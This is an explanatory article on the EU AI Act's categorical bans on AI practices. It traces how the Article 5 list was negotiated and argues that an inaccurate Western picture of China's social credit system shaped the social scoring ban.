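# Categorical bans on AI practices: how they are drawn and whether they match reality

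## What a ban on an AI practice is

A categorical ban on an AI practice is a law that forbids a whole class of AI uses without weighing costs and benefits in each case. "Practice" covers supplying an AI system as well as using one. The best-known bans are in Article 5 of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. Eight have applied since 2 February 2025 and two more since 2 December 2026.

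One of the eight bans covers social scoring, the rating of people over time by their behaviour or characteristics. European lawmakers wrote it with China in mind, where they pictured the state giving every citizen a single score. Researchers who studied the Chinese social credit system found no such national score. The ban is nevertheless in force, and it applies to public bodies and private firms with no connection to China.

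Lawmakers can be wrong about what happens in a foreign country and still ban something harmful at home. They can also start from good evidence but word the ban so that it allows the harm. A ban should therefore be judged separately on whether it was based on fact, whether its wording covers the harm, and whether it still works when people try to get around it.

### The layers of the AI Act

The Act sorts AI systems into four layers by risk. Article 5 prohibits the top layer, which the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025; "the Guidelines") describe as practices that pose an unacceptable risk to fundamental rights and to the Union's values. The next layer holds "high-risk" systems, which are lawful as long as the companies and authorities behind them meet duties such as risk management, data quality control and human oversight.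 The European Commission's *AI Act*, a public overview of the law, places software that sorts job applications, scores exams or rates loan applicants in this layer. The third layer has transparency duties. For instance, providers of image and text generators must mark their output as AI-made. The Act leaves other systems largely unregulated, apart from voluntary codes of conduct.

High-risk systems and banned practices differ in who judges the risk. A company with a high-risk system assesses the dangers of its own product, reduces them and continues to sell it. The scholarly chapter *Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) describes bans as a top-down approach, in which lawmakers assess the risk beforehand and nobody reassesses it in individual cases. So the maker of an exam-scoring tool can answer a complaint with better data or closer supervision by teachers, but a tool that reads pupils' emotions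 in class stays banned however accurate it becomes, unless it serves a medical or safety purpose.

The bans in Article 5 are also harder to change than the main high-risk list. The Commission can add uses to that list or remove them by delegated act, a decision it makes under powers delegated by the legislature. Article 5 can be changed only through new legislation, as the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) explains, so the two bans of December 2026 needed an amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

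The same amending law postponed the high-risk duties. For systems on the list of sensitive uses, the starting date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, it moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The delay matters for the bans because the Act was designed on the expectation that most systems exempted from a ban would have to meet the high-risk duties instead. Most of those duties don't apply until December 2027, though other laws still do, especially those on data protection and discrimination.

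### A practice and a technology

The bans in Article 5 apply to three acts, not to building or owning a system. The first is placing a system on the market, which means supplying it commercially in the Union for the first time, whether for money or free, by download or over the internet. The second is putting it into service, which also covers an authority that builds a system for its own use. The third is using it. The ban on live face recognition by police covers only use, so a company may sell the equipment.

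The Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a system reaches the market. For example, the European Commission says developers may experiment with manipulative techniques that would be illegal in a consumer product. The exemption does not cover tests on people in real-world conditions. Similarly, the 2026 amending law's ban on AI-made intimate images is not meant to stop providers from developing the technical ability to generate or alter images.

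The Act treats emotion recognition differently depending on who uses it and why. An employer who uses it to read the mood of staff breaks Article 5. If the employer's purpose is medical or concerns safety, the ban does not apply and the system is high-risk, as it is in most other settings. An autistic person who uses such a system privately to help read other people's faces has no duties under the Act, though the company that supplied it does. Similarly, a bank's credit score is normally high-risk and is prohibited only if it meets every condition of the social scoring ban.

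The drawback of this approach is that a supplier often cannot know whether a customer's use will be prohibited. A general-purpose system that recognises emotions may be used in a clinic or in a call centre. Under the Guidelines, the supplier should exclude prohibited uses in its terms, give proper instructions and act when it learns of misuse. An employer who ignores those terms is still liable under the ban.

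### The ten prohibited practices

In plain words, and without most of their exceptions, these are the eight bans that have applied since 2 February 2025:

- (a) manipulating or deceiving people in ways that distort their behaviour and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm;
- (b) exploiting weaknesses that come from age, disability or a person's social or economic situation, with the same kind of result;
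- (c) social scoring that leads to bad treatment in an unrelated setting, or to treatment that is unjustified or disproportionate;
- (d) predicting that a person will commit a crime solely from a profile or from personality traits;
- (e) building or enlarging face recognition databases by untargeted collection of pictures from the internet or security cameras;
- (f) inferring people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons;
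- (g) sorting individuals by their biometric data, such as facial features, to deduce race, politics, union membership, beliefs or sexuality;
- (h) live remote biometric identification by police in public places, meaning the recognition of people at a distance against a database, outside a few narrow exceptions.

Two more have applied since 2 December 2026:

- (ba) making realistic intimate or sexually explicit images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent;
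- (bb) making child sexual abuse material.

The Commission's public overview counts nine practices, because it treats the last two as one.

Each line summarises a longer clause, and a ban applies only if every condition in its clause is met. *Prohibited practices*, a guide by Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, gives examples for the eight older bans, including a toy that encourages children to attempt dangerous challenges and a call centre that tracks its employees' anger through webcams and voice recognition.

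### Whom the bans bind

Under the Act, a provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and supplies it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. Either can be a company, a public body or an individual. A city that writes its own scoring software and runs it is both. When employees operate a system on their employer's instructions, the employer is the deployer, not the employees. The Act also covers firms outside Europe if they supply systems in the Union or if people there use the output.

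Individuals acting in a purely personal, non-professional capacity have no deployer duties under the Act, though the European Commission does not regard criminal activity as personal in this sense. The Act also excludes systems that serve exclusively military, defence or national security purposes. This exclusion depends on the purpose of the use, regardless of who carries it out. Article 5 therefore does not restrict an intelligence agency that runs live face recognition for national security, but it does restrict a police force that uses it to look for a robbery suspect. The Act mostly exempts free and open-source software from its other rules, but not from the bans.

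Article 5's bans also apply only where an "AI system" is involved. The European Commission's *Article 3*, an online edition of the Act's definitions, defines this as a machine-based system that works with some degree of autonomy and may, but need not, adapt after deployment. Such a system "infers" from its input how to produce a result, for instance a forecast, a text, a piece of advice or a decision, and that result can affect the physical world or a digital one. Its objectives may be stated openly or only implied. The Bundesnetzagentur breaks this definition into seven elements, and the Commission has issued separate guidelines on the definition alone. A clerk who adds up residents' good and bad deeds in a paper ledger operates no AI system, so Article 5 does not apply, whatever the consequences for the residents.

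A breach of Article 5 carries the highest fine in the Act, up to 35 million euros or, for a company, up to 7% of its worldwide turnover in the previous year, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, the limit is the lower of the two figures, as Jarovsky notes in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026), an issue of her newsletter on AI law. The EU's own institutions face at most 1.5 million euros, and each member state decides whether, and how much, its authorities can fine public bodies. This is a considerable gap for a ban like the one on social scoring, which grew out of fear of what a state might do.

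The Guidelines run to more than 130 pages and explain in detail how the Commission interprets the first eight bans, but they are not binding. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, so a company that followed the Guidelines could still lose its case. The Commission approved the text on 4 February 2025, two days after the bans began to apply, and only as a draft. According to the European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2025), the text would become applicable on formal adoption, once every language version was ready. The Bundesnetzagentur reports that those versions have been available since 29 July 2025.

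### Rules, standards and poor fit

Lawmakers can write a prohibition as a bright-line rule or as a standard. A bright-line rule, such as a speed limit of 50 kilometres per hour, specifies in advance the few plain facts that establish a breach. A standard, such as "drive safely", is a legal test whose content courts and officials settle case by case, considering circumstances such as the weather and traffic.

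The speed limit is clear and easy to enforce, but it fits its purpose imperfectly. If the purpose is to prevent accidents, the limit is over-inclusive because it prohibits some driving that endangers hardly anyone, such as doing 60 on an empty, dry, straight road at dawn. It is also under-inclusive because it allows some dangerous driving, such as doing 45 through fog past a school. A rule to "drive safely" could in principle deal correctly with both cases, but drivers would not know beforehand exactly what it prohibited, and two judges might interpret it differently.

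A categorical ban need not be a bright-line rule, and Article 5 mixes rules with standards. The ban on reading emotions at work is fairly close to a bright-line rule, since it depends on whether an AI system infers emotions in a workplace. The ban on manipulation requires "significant harm", and the ban on social scoring depends partly on whether the treatment of a person is "disproportionate". Those are standards, and people can argue at length about whether they are met.

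The European Commission writes in its Guidelines that applying Article 5 "will require a case-by-case assessment", which seems at odds with a categorical ban. For most of the bans, an authority only checks whether the facts meet all the conditions, and if they do, the practice is banned whatever its benefits. Social scoring is harder to reconcile with a categorical ban. A welfare office cannot defend a prohibited score by showing that it saves public money. But if the data came from a related setting, the office can argue that its treatment of claimants was justified and proportionate, and if that argument succeeds, the score was not prohibited.

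## How practices got onto the European list

The list in Article 5 took about five years to write and changed considerably in that time. The European Commission drafts EU laws. The Council of the EU, which represents national governments, and the elected European Parliament amend the draft, and the three then settle their differences in closed negotiations called trilogues.

| Stage | Added or widened | Cut or narrowed | Who pressed for what |
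|---|---|---|---|
| Expert group, 2018–2019 | Draft red lines, including citizen scoring and identification by face | The terms "red lines" and "non-negotiable" | Ethicists and consumer advocates for red lines, industry members against |
| White paper, early 2020 | In a leaked draft, a temporary ban on face recognition in public places | The temporary ban | Digital rights groups for the ban, unnamed "stakeholders" against |
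| Commission proposal, April 2021 | Four bans: subliminal manipulation, exploiting vulnerable groups, scoring by public authorities, live biometric identification by police | Requested bans on predictive policing and on AI in border control and welfare | 62 civil society groups for a longer list, some governments for police use of face recognition |
| Joint Opinion, June 2021 (advice only) | A call for wider bans and several new ones | Nothing | Data protection authorities |
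| Council position, 2022 | Scoring by private bodies | The Act's reach over national security | France and at least eight other governments for the exemption |
| Parliament position, June 2023 | Four new bans, deceptive techniques, live biometric identification by anyone | The police exceptions | Civil society groups and data protection authorities |
| Final negotiation, December 2023 | Parliament's four new bans, in narrower form | The total ban on live identification, and the ban on emotion recognition by police and border guards | Governments for their police and border forces |

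### Red lines in the expert group

In June 2018 the Commission appointed a High-Level Expert Group of 52 people, whose first task was to write ethics guidelines for AI. In *No red lines*, Klöver and Fanta counted 23 members from companies such as Nokia, Google and IBM, or 26 from industry if lobbying associations are included. Only four members were experts in ethics.

Thomas Metzinger, an ethics researcher at the University of Mainz, and Urs Bergmann, who develops algorithms for the retailer Zalando, had the job of defining red lines, things nobody in Europe should do with AI. After several workshops, their list included research on autonomous weapons, citizen scoring as they believed China practised it, automatic facial identification, and AI systems that operate in disguise. Metzinger told two journalists that industry members then pushed to delete the term "red lines" from the whole document.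 Ursula Pachl of the European consumer organisation BEUC said Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, head of the lobby group DIGITALEUROPE, had made sure it was deleted. Bonefeld-Dahl did not comment. In *AI at the service of society*, slides for the European Parliament, Metzinger (2019) wrote, "There are no non-negotiable Red Lines any more."

This account comes from members who lost the argument. In DIGITALEUROPE's *AI Ethics guidelines* (2019), Bonefeld-Dahl called the finished text a breakthrough and credited the group's diversity. Even Metzinger thought it the best document of its kind in the world. The same expert group also brought back one of the red lines within months, when its policy recommendations of June 2019 called for a ban on mass scoring of citizens.

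### The moratorium that disappeared

In January 2020 a draft of the Commission's white paper on AI, a policy document that prepares for legislation, leaked. According to the law firm Slaughter and May's briefing *European Commission unveils bold European approach to AI regulation*, the draft floated a ban of three to five years on face recognition in public spaces, during which regulators would work out how to assess and manage the risks. But the drafters feared that a ban might hold back the technology, and they preferred to apply existing data protection law in full.

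The final white paper of 19 February 2020 contained no ban. Mayer Brown (2020), another law firm, linked the change to concerns that "various stakeholders" had raised after the leak, but did not name them. Statewatch's *EU backtracks on plans to ban facial recognition* records that Margrethe Vestager, a vice-president of the Commission, instead promised a European debate about which circumstances, if any, might justify the technology.

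The consultation on the white paper drew more than 1,200 responses. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021), the study of problems, options and costs that accompanied the later proposal, reports the results. Of those who answered, 28% wanted a general ban on remote biometric identification in public spaces and 29% wanted specific EU rules before anyone used it. Another 15% would allow it in certain cases and under conditions, and only 6% saw no need for more rules. Respondents chose whether to take part, so these figures do not measure European opinion. France, Finland, Denmark and the Czech Republic argued that public security might justify using the technology under strict legal conditions.

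### Four bans in April 2021

Campaigners now tried to get red lines into the law itself. In January 2021 European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of campaign groups, and 61 other organisations asked the Commission to prohibit biometric mass surveillance, AI at borders, social scoring and predictive policing (EPIC, *Civil Society Groups Urge EU to Prohibit Certain Red-Line Uses of AI*, 2021). A letter from 116 members of the European Parliament followed in March, and one from 56 organisations on 1 April, according to EDRi (2021).

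Then a draft of the law leaked. It prohibited some practices, but one clause allowed exceptions so broad that, according to EDRi's *Open letter AI and fundamental rights* (2021), it undermined "the very principle of a prohibition". The letter also criticised the lack of bans on predictive policing and on the recognition of sensitive characteristics.

The Commission's proposal of 21 April 2021 contained four bans. The first two covered subliminal techniques that distort a person's behaviour and the exploitation of groups made vulnerable by age or disability, and applied only where physical or psychological harm was likely. The third barred public authorities from running social scoring systems. The fourth barred police from using live remote biometric identification in public places, apart from listed exceptions such as an imminent terrorist threat.

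### The evidence the Commission offered

Before the proposal came out, the Commission's Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which reviews drafts of impact assessments, rejected the first draft in December 2020. Its criticisms, published in the European Commission's *Regulatory Scrutiny Board Opinion* (2021), included a demand for "a firm justification on what basis it selects the four prohibited practices". The Board also asked for alternatives. It approved a revised draft in March 2021 and did not raise the selection again; its remaining criticism concerned costs.

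In the published assessment, the evidence was strongest for live face recognition. The Commission listed cameras at a Madrid station, a Greek police contract worth 4 million euros and German plans, by then on hold, for 134 railway stations and 14 airports. It also cited a Swedish regulator's fine against a school for using face recognition and a British appeal court's ruling in August 2020 that the South Wales Police programme was unlawful. These cases show that face recognition was in use and had breached people's rights, but also that existing law could stop some of it. The school case did not involve police, the only users that the ban restricts.

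The Commission argued against social scoring mainly on the basis of values, saying that scoring on a mass scale would conflict with democracy, dignity and equality before the law. It gave its examples in a single footnote, which cited China's 2014 plan for a social credit system, the Danish Gladsaxe system and SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting welfare abuse that a court had found opaque and too intrusive.

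The Commission offered less evidence on manipulation. It cited a Council of Europe declaration, submissions to a White House inquiry and magazine articles about digital assistants to argue that companies could design toys and assistants to influence people without their awareness. It described no case of such a product harming a European. On the exploitation of vulnerable groups, it cited guidance on children and AI and an experiment by Anna-Lisa Vollmer (2018), in which children gave in to peer pressure from a group of robots while adults resisted.

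The Commission had more concrete cases for several practices it decided not to ban. It named police prediction tools in the Netherlands, Germany, Italy and Spain, and suspected discrimination in the profiling of unemployed people in Denmark, Poland and Austria. It also noted that a speech recognition system used in Britain to catch cheating in English tests had reportedly led to the wrongful deportation of up to 7,000 people. Civil society groups had asked for bans covering policing, welfare and borders. The Commission answered that such systems could be useful with safeguards, and might even reduce the bias of human officials, so it preferred to require transparency, accuracy and human oversight. That argument is reasonable, but it means the amount of documented harm did not decide which practices it banned.

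The Commission's method for choosing the bans also differed from its method for the high-risk list. For the high-risk list, it set out ten criteria, such as the severity of the harm and whether it can be reversed, and applied them to a large pool of AI uses, though it conceded that robust evidence of harm was scarce because of a lack of data and monitoring. It described no comparable test for the bans. The digital rights organisation Access Now, in its *Submission to the European Commissions Consultation on the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), asked for criteria that would define "unacceptable risk", so that lawmakers could add practices as evidence emerged.

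### The data protection authorities object

In *Joint Opinion 5/2021*, published on 18 June 2021, the EDPB and EDPS warned that the conditions attached to the bans limited them so much that Article 5 could become "meaningless in practice". National data protection authorities sit on the EDPB, and the EDPS supervises the EU's own institutions. Neither body votes on legislation. Their examples included the requirement of physical or psychological harm and the restriction of the scoring ban to public authorities, since social media and cloud companies can also score people.

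They objected to the distinction between live and later face recognition. A system can identify thousands of people within a few hours, so a delay protects hardly anyone, and demonstrators may stay at home if they expect the police to go through the recordings afterwards. They also doubted that the exceptions would stay rare, because there would almost always be enough suspects at large to justify running the system continuously. They therefore called for a general ban on the automated recognition of faces, gait, voices and other human features in public spaces, by anyone and for any purpose.

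They also wanted to ban using biometric data to sort people by traits such as ethnicity or sexual orientation, assessing individuals' risk of offending, and inferring emotions, except for purposes such as health or research. All three bans later entered the Act in narrower form.

### The Council and the Parliament

García Majado, in *Prohibited AI Practices under the EU AI Act*, found that the national governments, acting through the Council, proposed changes to the Commission's bans but no new ones. One change, which the Parliament also wanted, made the law considerably stricter by extending the scoring ban to private bodies.

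The governments fought harder over the scope of the whole Act. Maggiore, Miñano and Schumann (2025) obtained more than 100 documents from meetings of the member states' ambassadors for *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation*. On 18 November 2022 the French representative insisted that the exclusion of security and defence "must be maintained at all costs". The Commission had excluded only systems for exclusively military purposes. France wanted the exclusion to cover any authority acting for national security, and Italy, Hungary, Romania, Sweden, the Czech Republic, Lithuania, Finland and Bulgaria later backed this position. A Parliament source who took part in the talks called this one of the toughest battles and said, "we lost it".

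The Parliament, by contrast, voted in June 2023 to add the four bans on crime prediction, face databases, emotion recognition and biometric sorting. It widened the ban on manipulation from subliminal techniques to deliberately manipulative or deceptive ones, reasoning that people can be fooled by techniques they can perceive. It also wanted to ban everyone from using live biometric identification in public spaces, without exceptions, and to require a judge's authorisation to search recorded footage for faces.

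### The bargain of December 2023

The minutes that Maggiore and colleagues obtained show governments defending particular police powers as the ambassadors prepared their answer in the autumn of 2023. In October, Spain, which chaired the Council and already used predictive policing, called it an important tool for law enforcement. Ireland, Finland and the Czech Republic also opposed a complete ban. Denmark accepted a ban on emotion recognition only where there was a risk of discrimination, and the Netherlands, Portugal and Slovakia took a similar view. France wrote on 24 November that police must remain able to search for someone by a badge or accessory that expresses a religious or political belief, if that person was involved in violent extremism or posed a terrorist risk.

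The main dispute was over live face recognition. France, Italy, Cyprus, Estonia, Latvia, Bulgaria and Hungary pushed for a longer list of crimes that would justify its use, and several governments wanted to add dozens. Greece demanded that prisons and border zones be exempt from any ban. The final negotiation began on 6 December, and the participants spent a day and a half in one room. An official who was there recalled that they reached the prohibitions only at six in the morning, when everyone was exhausted after a night of talks.

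The Parliament kept its four new bans, but the governments secured limits on most of them. The ban on emotion recognition covers workplaces and education but not the police and border authorities, which the Parliament had included. The ban on crime prediction applies only to assessments based "solely" on a profile or personality traits. Police may use live face recognition to look for suspects in 16 kinds of crime, and in some other cases, with safeguards such as outside authorisation. Searches of recorded footage stayed off the list of bans. The exemption for national security remained.

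The leaked minutes are good evidence of what governments asked for, but weaker evidence of what the law now permits. Anton Ekker, a Dutch digital rights lawyer interviewed by the journalists, warned against reading every exception as a permission, because national constitutions and other laws still apply. Industry opposed red lines in 2019. Technology companies also lobbied heavily in 2023, but Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) describes a campaign about foundation models, the adaptable models behind products such as ChatGPT. By the end, the documented pressure to narrow the bans came mainly from governments.

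### Four kinds of justification

Lawmakers and their advisers gave four kinds of reasons for the eight original bans, and most bans rest on more than one kind.

- **Incompatibility with fundamental rights.** Supporters invoked this for every ban. It carries most of the weight for biometric sorting, which the data protection authorities opposed as discrimination, and for crime prediction, which they considered an affront to human dignity.
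- **Documented harm in Europe.** Live face recognition has the best record, with court rulings and fines. Scoring had the Dutch judgment. The ban on face databases followed a scandal over Clearview AI, a company that had built one from pictures on the internet.
- **A foreign example.** This applies only to social scoring, a ban that Genicot, in *Scoring the European citizen in the AI era*, describes as explicitly inspired by China.
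- **Precaution.** The bans on manipulation and on exploiting weaknesses rest mainly on what AI might soon do. So does much of the case against emotion recognition, where lawmakers doubted that the technology works and feared that it could lead to unfair treatment.

An argument from rights does not depend on how often a practice occurs. If it is wrong to sort people by religion from their faces, lawmakers can ban the practice without waiting for many victims. But the same argument often applies to uses that a ban leaves out, so it cannot explain where the ban stops. García Majado points out that emotion recognition is no more reliable at a border than in an office, and that a migrant facing a border guard has even less power than an employee facing a manager. Similarly, a private security firm's live face recognition can make people feel watched just as a police system does. García Majado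 concludes that lawmakers should have explained why they treated these uses differently, not that they had to ban them too.

### Bargaining and the factual record

There is a good case for settling such a list by political bargaining. No study can determine how much anonymity in a public square is worth compared with a better chance of finding a kidnapped child. The Commission itself classed the benefit of fewer risks to safety and fundamental rights as "not quantifiable" in draft assessment tables that the Scrutiny Board attached to its opinion. Elected politicians can weigh such things and answer to voters for the result, unlike officials with a scoring method. García Majado calls Article 5 the expression of a considered consensus, and notes that more prohibition does not necessarily protect rights better, since AI can also serve public safety, healthcare or artistic freedom. Strictly requiring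 evidence would also favour whoever deploys a new technology first, because data on harm accumulate only after people have suffered it.

The case against is that several disputes were about facts, such as whether software can read emotions from a face and whether police catch more dangerous suspects with live face recognition. The Commission defended its exceptions for police without giving figures on arrests made or attacks prevented. Governments that wanted more exceptions asserted that these were useful, in meetings whose minutes became public only because journalists obtained them. The Commission's study could not support the Parliament's four additions, because it was written for a proposal that did not contain them and it argued against a ban on predictive policing.

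The objection therefore applies more strongly to the limits of a ban than to the decision to ban a practice. A legislature may refuse on principle to let the state or an employer treat people in a certain way. But when it lets the police do what it forbids a school to do, it is claiming that the police need to do it, and that claim requires evidence. Without that evidence, a court interpreting "solely" has little to rely on beyond the wording and the preamble, and a later legislature cannot easily tell whether the reason for the exception still holds.

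## How an imagined Chinese score shaped the bans

When European lawmakers banned social scoring, they had in mind a Chinese system that many people in Europe and the United States knew, or thought they knew. In the popular picture, the Chinese state uses AI to give each of its 1.4 billion citizens a single score based on surveillance footage, purchases and social media posts. People with low scores supposedly cannot board a train, borrow money or send their children to a good school.

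Scholars and lawyers repeated this account as fact. According to *A review of modern surveillance techniques and their presence in our society* (2022), access to healthcare, education and travel in China depends on a person's score, and AI systems automatically deduct points when a camera catches someone jaywalking. In *Prohibited practices under the draft AI Act*, the law firm Taylor Wessing gave its clients a similar description as its example of what the European ban would cover, and called such scoring "an already real threat".

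The real social credit system is a loose collection of compliance records, blacklists and local programmes, and most of it concerns companies. Researchers had pointed this out well before the Commission proposed its ban. *Global AI Ethics* (2019), a review of the social effects of AI, noted that articles about a Chinese citizen score appeared almost every day, although no unified score existed and evaluations did not use face recognition data.

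### Where the picture came from

In 2014 the State Council, China's cabinet, published an outline for building a social credit system by 2020. *Transforming Society for the Better?*, a student paper by Aldendorff on Chinese and Western reactions to the system, says the main aims were for officials to share records, supervise markets more closely, help courts enforce their judgments, and reward "sincerity" while punishing its absence. The Chinese word for credit, *xinyong*, covers honesty and integrity as well as the ability to repay a debt. The outline used it in both senses, so foreign readers had some reason to read it as a plan for grading people's characters.

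But the outline did not propose to score the population. *On Social Machines for Algorithmic Regulation* (2019) distinguishes the national plans, under which officials either put a person on a list or don't, from some cities' experiments, which used points. In *China's social credit score*, an article for the German think tank MERICS, Brussee likewise found no mention of large-scale scoring of individuals in the main blueprints. He did find that in late 2016 the State Council said it would "explore the establishment of a personal integrity score management system". Anyone who predicted in 2017 that China might score its citizens could therefore cite an official document, but it was a mistake to describe an idea under discussion as a system in operation.

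Many of the most vivid details came from Sesame Credit, a private, voluntary credit score and loyalty scheme that an affiliate of the online retailer Alibaba launched in 2015. It was meant for a country where few people had credit cards and lenders knew little about their customers. Users receive between 350 and 950 points, and Aldendorff lists their purchases, bill payments, education and friends' scores among the factors. The scheme's technology director told an interviewer that a person who played video games for ten hours a day would be considered idle, and that frequent buyers of nappies were probably parents and more likely to be responsible. Fortune (2015) described a mobile game in which users guessed whether their friends had higher scores than they did.

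Kobie (2022), in *The complicated truth about China's social credit system*, points out that journalists and researchers often mistook this scheme for the government's own. According to AsiaGlobal Online, a Hong Kong policy journal, the central bank had concerns about competition and conflicts of interest and withheld formal authorisation from the commercial pilots. Brussee adds that the bank eventually refused Alibaba's company a credit licence. The part of the supposed state system that most alarmed foreign readers therefore belonged to a private product.

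*Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures* (2019) conflates Sesame Credit with a separate court blacklist. It describes a Chinese scoring system, "reminiscent of a Black Mirror episode" and linked to Sesame Credit, that bans people from flights and hotels if they have poor scores, which may result from buying video games. The detail about video games probably comes from the director's interview. The bans come from the court blacklist, a public list of people who fail to obey judgments they are able to obey. People are put on that list because of a court case, without any scoring.

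The comparison with *Black Mirror*, a British science fiction series, refers to "Nosedive", an episode first shown in October 2016. Its characters use their phones to rate friends, colleagues and strangers, and their average rating affects their opportunities in life. The ratings don't come from a government, so the episode is closer to a satire of social media than to any Chinese policy. Still, it gave journalists an image for a policy that was otherwise hard to picture.

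| Part of the popular picture | Likely origin |
|---|---|
| Everyone has a score of several hundred points | Sesame Credit and a few city programmes |
| Purchases and friends change the score | Sesame Credit |
| Low scorers cannot fly or take fast trains | The court blacklist, which uses no score |
| Cameras deduct points for jaywalking | Separate video surveillance projects, mixed with city programmes in which officials wrote down offences by hand |
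| People rate one another all day | "Nosedive" |

### Headlines and speeches

Aldendorff compared coverage in American and British broadsheets and tabloids with the response in China. She found many headlines with the phrase "Orwellian nightmare", often next to words like "chilling" or "creepy", and several comparisons with "Nosedive". Most articles focused on punishments and rewards. Some of their facts were correct. In 2018, for example, several outlets reported that blacklists had stopped Chinese citizens from buying travel tickets more than 20 million times. Readers who saw that figure in an article about citizen scores would naturally conclude that the scores had caused the travel bans.

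Her selection was small, and she warns that it does not represent the international reaction. She also noticed that by 2019 more newspapers were looking into the details and correcting earlier mistakes, but the mistakes persisted. *Blending Fact and Fiction*, published on the website ChinaTalk, lists the common ones and notes a more recent one, the claim that social credit is part of a total surveillance system with face recognition cameras.

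Framing of this kind can change opinions even among people who live with the system. In *Media framing and public support for China's social credit system*, Xu, Krueger and colleagues (2025) ran a survey experiment with 1,600 people in China. They varied whether the system was given a Western or a Chinese framing and whether it monitored financial or social behaviour. Based on the results, they expect that exposure to the Western framing would reduce support. The experiment did not include Europeans, who have no experience of the system to compare with what they read.

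Politicians used the same language. In a 2018 speech Mike Pence, then vice-president of the United States, said China's rulers planned to introduce by 2020 "an Orwellian system premised on controlling virtually every facet of human life". By then Western fears had become tied to China's official 2020 deadline, and many people expected a finished national system to start that year.

### How the picture reached European lawmakers

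China had already appeared in the expert group's draft red lines and in a footnote to the Commission's impact assessment. When Margrethe Vestager presented the proposal in April 2021, she described a citizen who gets a poor social score for breaking traffic rules or paying the rent late. The score would then affect how the authorities treat him and how banks handle his request for credit, she said in a speech recorded by 1848, a Dutch service that tracks political documents. She gave no example of a European city or company that did this. The magazine Emerging Europe wrote that the new rules would forbid technology "already deployed across much of China".

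Advisory documents openly mentioned China. The European Economic and Social Committee, which advises on draft EU laws on behalf of employers, workers and other interest groups, warned that social scoring might gain ground in Europe as it was doing in China, where the government could even deny people access to public services. A study for the European Parliament on biometric recognition and behavioural detection referred to China's "social credit score system" when discussing mass surveillance. Brussee collected more extreme statements from parliamentary debates in Europe and from online commentaries. One claimed, "If your score drops to 950, you will be subject to re-education," although 950 is the highest possible score on Sesame Credit's scale.

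The idea also entered diplomacy. In the European Commission's *EU-US Trade and Technology Council Inaugural Joint Statement* (2021), issued that September, EU and US officials expressed concern that authoritarian governments "are piloting social scoring systems" to control society at scale. The passage is reproduced in *EU-US Trade and Technology Council*, a page from the AI policy group CAIDP. The officials named no country. "Piloting" was a more careful word than most politicians used, since several Chinese cities had run pilots.

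Thierry Breton, the commissioner for the internal market, made the clearest statement. In *Artificial intelligence*, Breton (2023) gave social scoring as his example of a dangerous use of AI. "China uses it to control individuals", he wrote, adding that the data came from people who did not know about it. He continued, "We are proposing to ban this type of artificial intelligence application in Europe."

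Genicot cites these words to show that China inspired the ban. They are good evidence of how a responsible commissioner explained the ban to the public, but weaker evidence of how officials drafted it, because Breton was speaking more than two years after the proposal, in a text based on a newspaper interview. The footnote in the impact assessment is better evidence of the drafting, and it shows that the Commission also knew of European cases. Genicot adds that legislators debated social scoring relatively little compared with live face recognition. Nearly everyone favoured the ban, so nobody had much reason to check the example.

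### Two terms that disappeared

The wording of the 2021 draft also suggests that the imagined Chinese score shaped the ban. The draft prohibited scoring by "public authorities", or on their behalf, to evaluate people's "trustworthiness". Both terms fit the popular picture of a state that grades its citizens' morals, and "trustworthy" is also the usual word in English translations of Chinese policy slogans. The ban adopted in 2024 contains neither term.

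One explanation for the change is that private companies also score people in harmful ways, and that "trustworthiness" was vague and too narrow to cover the many purposes of such scores. Another is that lawmakers had begun to realise, perhaps reluctantly, that the Chinese system they feared did not exist, and turned the ban towards European problems such as welfare scoring and automated credit decisions.

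The record fits the practical explanation better. The data protection authorities had already called for the extension to private bodies on practical grounds. In the document where it warned about China, the Economic and Social Committee also asked for this extension, so that companies could not use such scores to decide who gets a loan or mortgage. Breton's statement appeared after both the Council and the Parliament had adopted the extension, so people evidently still believed in the Chinese score after the words that seemed to refer to it had been removed. Some legislators may have changed their minds about China, but none of these documents shows it.

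A simpler objection to the whole inference is that the Act never mentions China. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* points out that the preamble bases the ban on dignity, non-discrimination and the risk that scoring excludes certain groups. These reasons don't depend on what happens in Rongcheng or Beijing, so they may be sound even if a false belief about China prompted lawmakers to think about scoring.

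The imagined score very probably helped put social scoring on the list of banned practices and shaped the first draft. But there is no evidence that the ban depended on it, since the Dutch judgment against SyRI came before the proposal.

The imagined Chinese score has also influenced how lawyers explain the final text. *The AI Act explained*, by the law firm Holla, describes a municipality that blacklists residents for failing to volunteer, returning library books late or not separating their rubbish, and likens this to China's system. The Commission's Guidelines describe a similar imaginary town. Such examples make the clause easy to understand, but they give little help to a welfare office that wants to know whether its fraud detection software is legal.

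### UNESCO and later laws

In November 2021, while the AI Act was still a draft, all 193 member states of UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, adopted a recommendation on AI ethics that was the first worldwide text against social scoring. Computer Weekly's *Unesco member states adopt AI ethics recommendation* notes that the text is not binding and that China was among the countries that adopted it. The text opposes using AI for "social scoring or mass surveillance purposes". South China Morning Post's *UN agency pushes global AI ethics norm* reports that Germany and Italy had proposed the wording on social scoring with China in mind, but that Gabriela Ramos, who spoke for UNESCO on the guidelines, named no country.

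English-language media scoffed at China's signature, according to *Isn't it AIronic* (2021), a newsletter by Trivium China, a consultancy that follows Chinese policy. But China could accept the clause on social scoring without changing anything, because the recommendation does not define the term and the Chinese government regards its own system as different from the universal score that foreigners describe. Much of the mockery focused on social scoring, though the clause's reference to surveillance was more awkward for Beijing. The *South China Morning Post* cited research by the British firm Comparitech, which found that 16 of the 20 most heavily surveilled cities in the world were in China.

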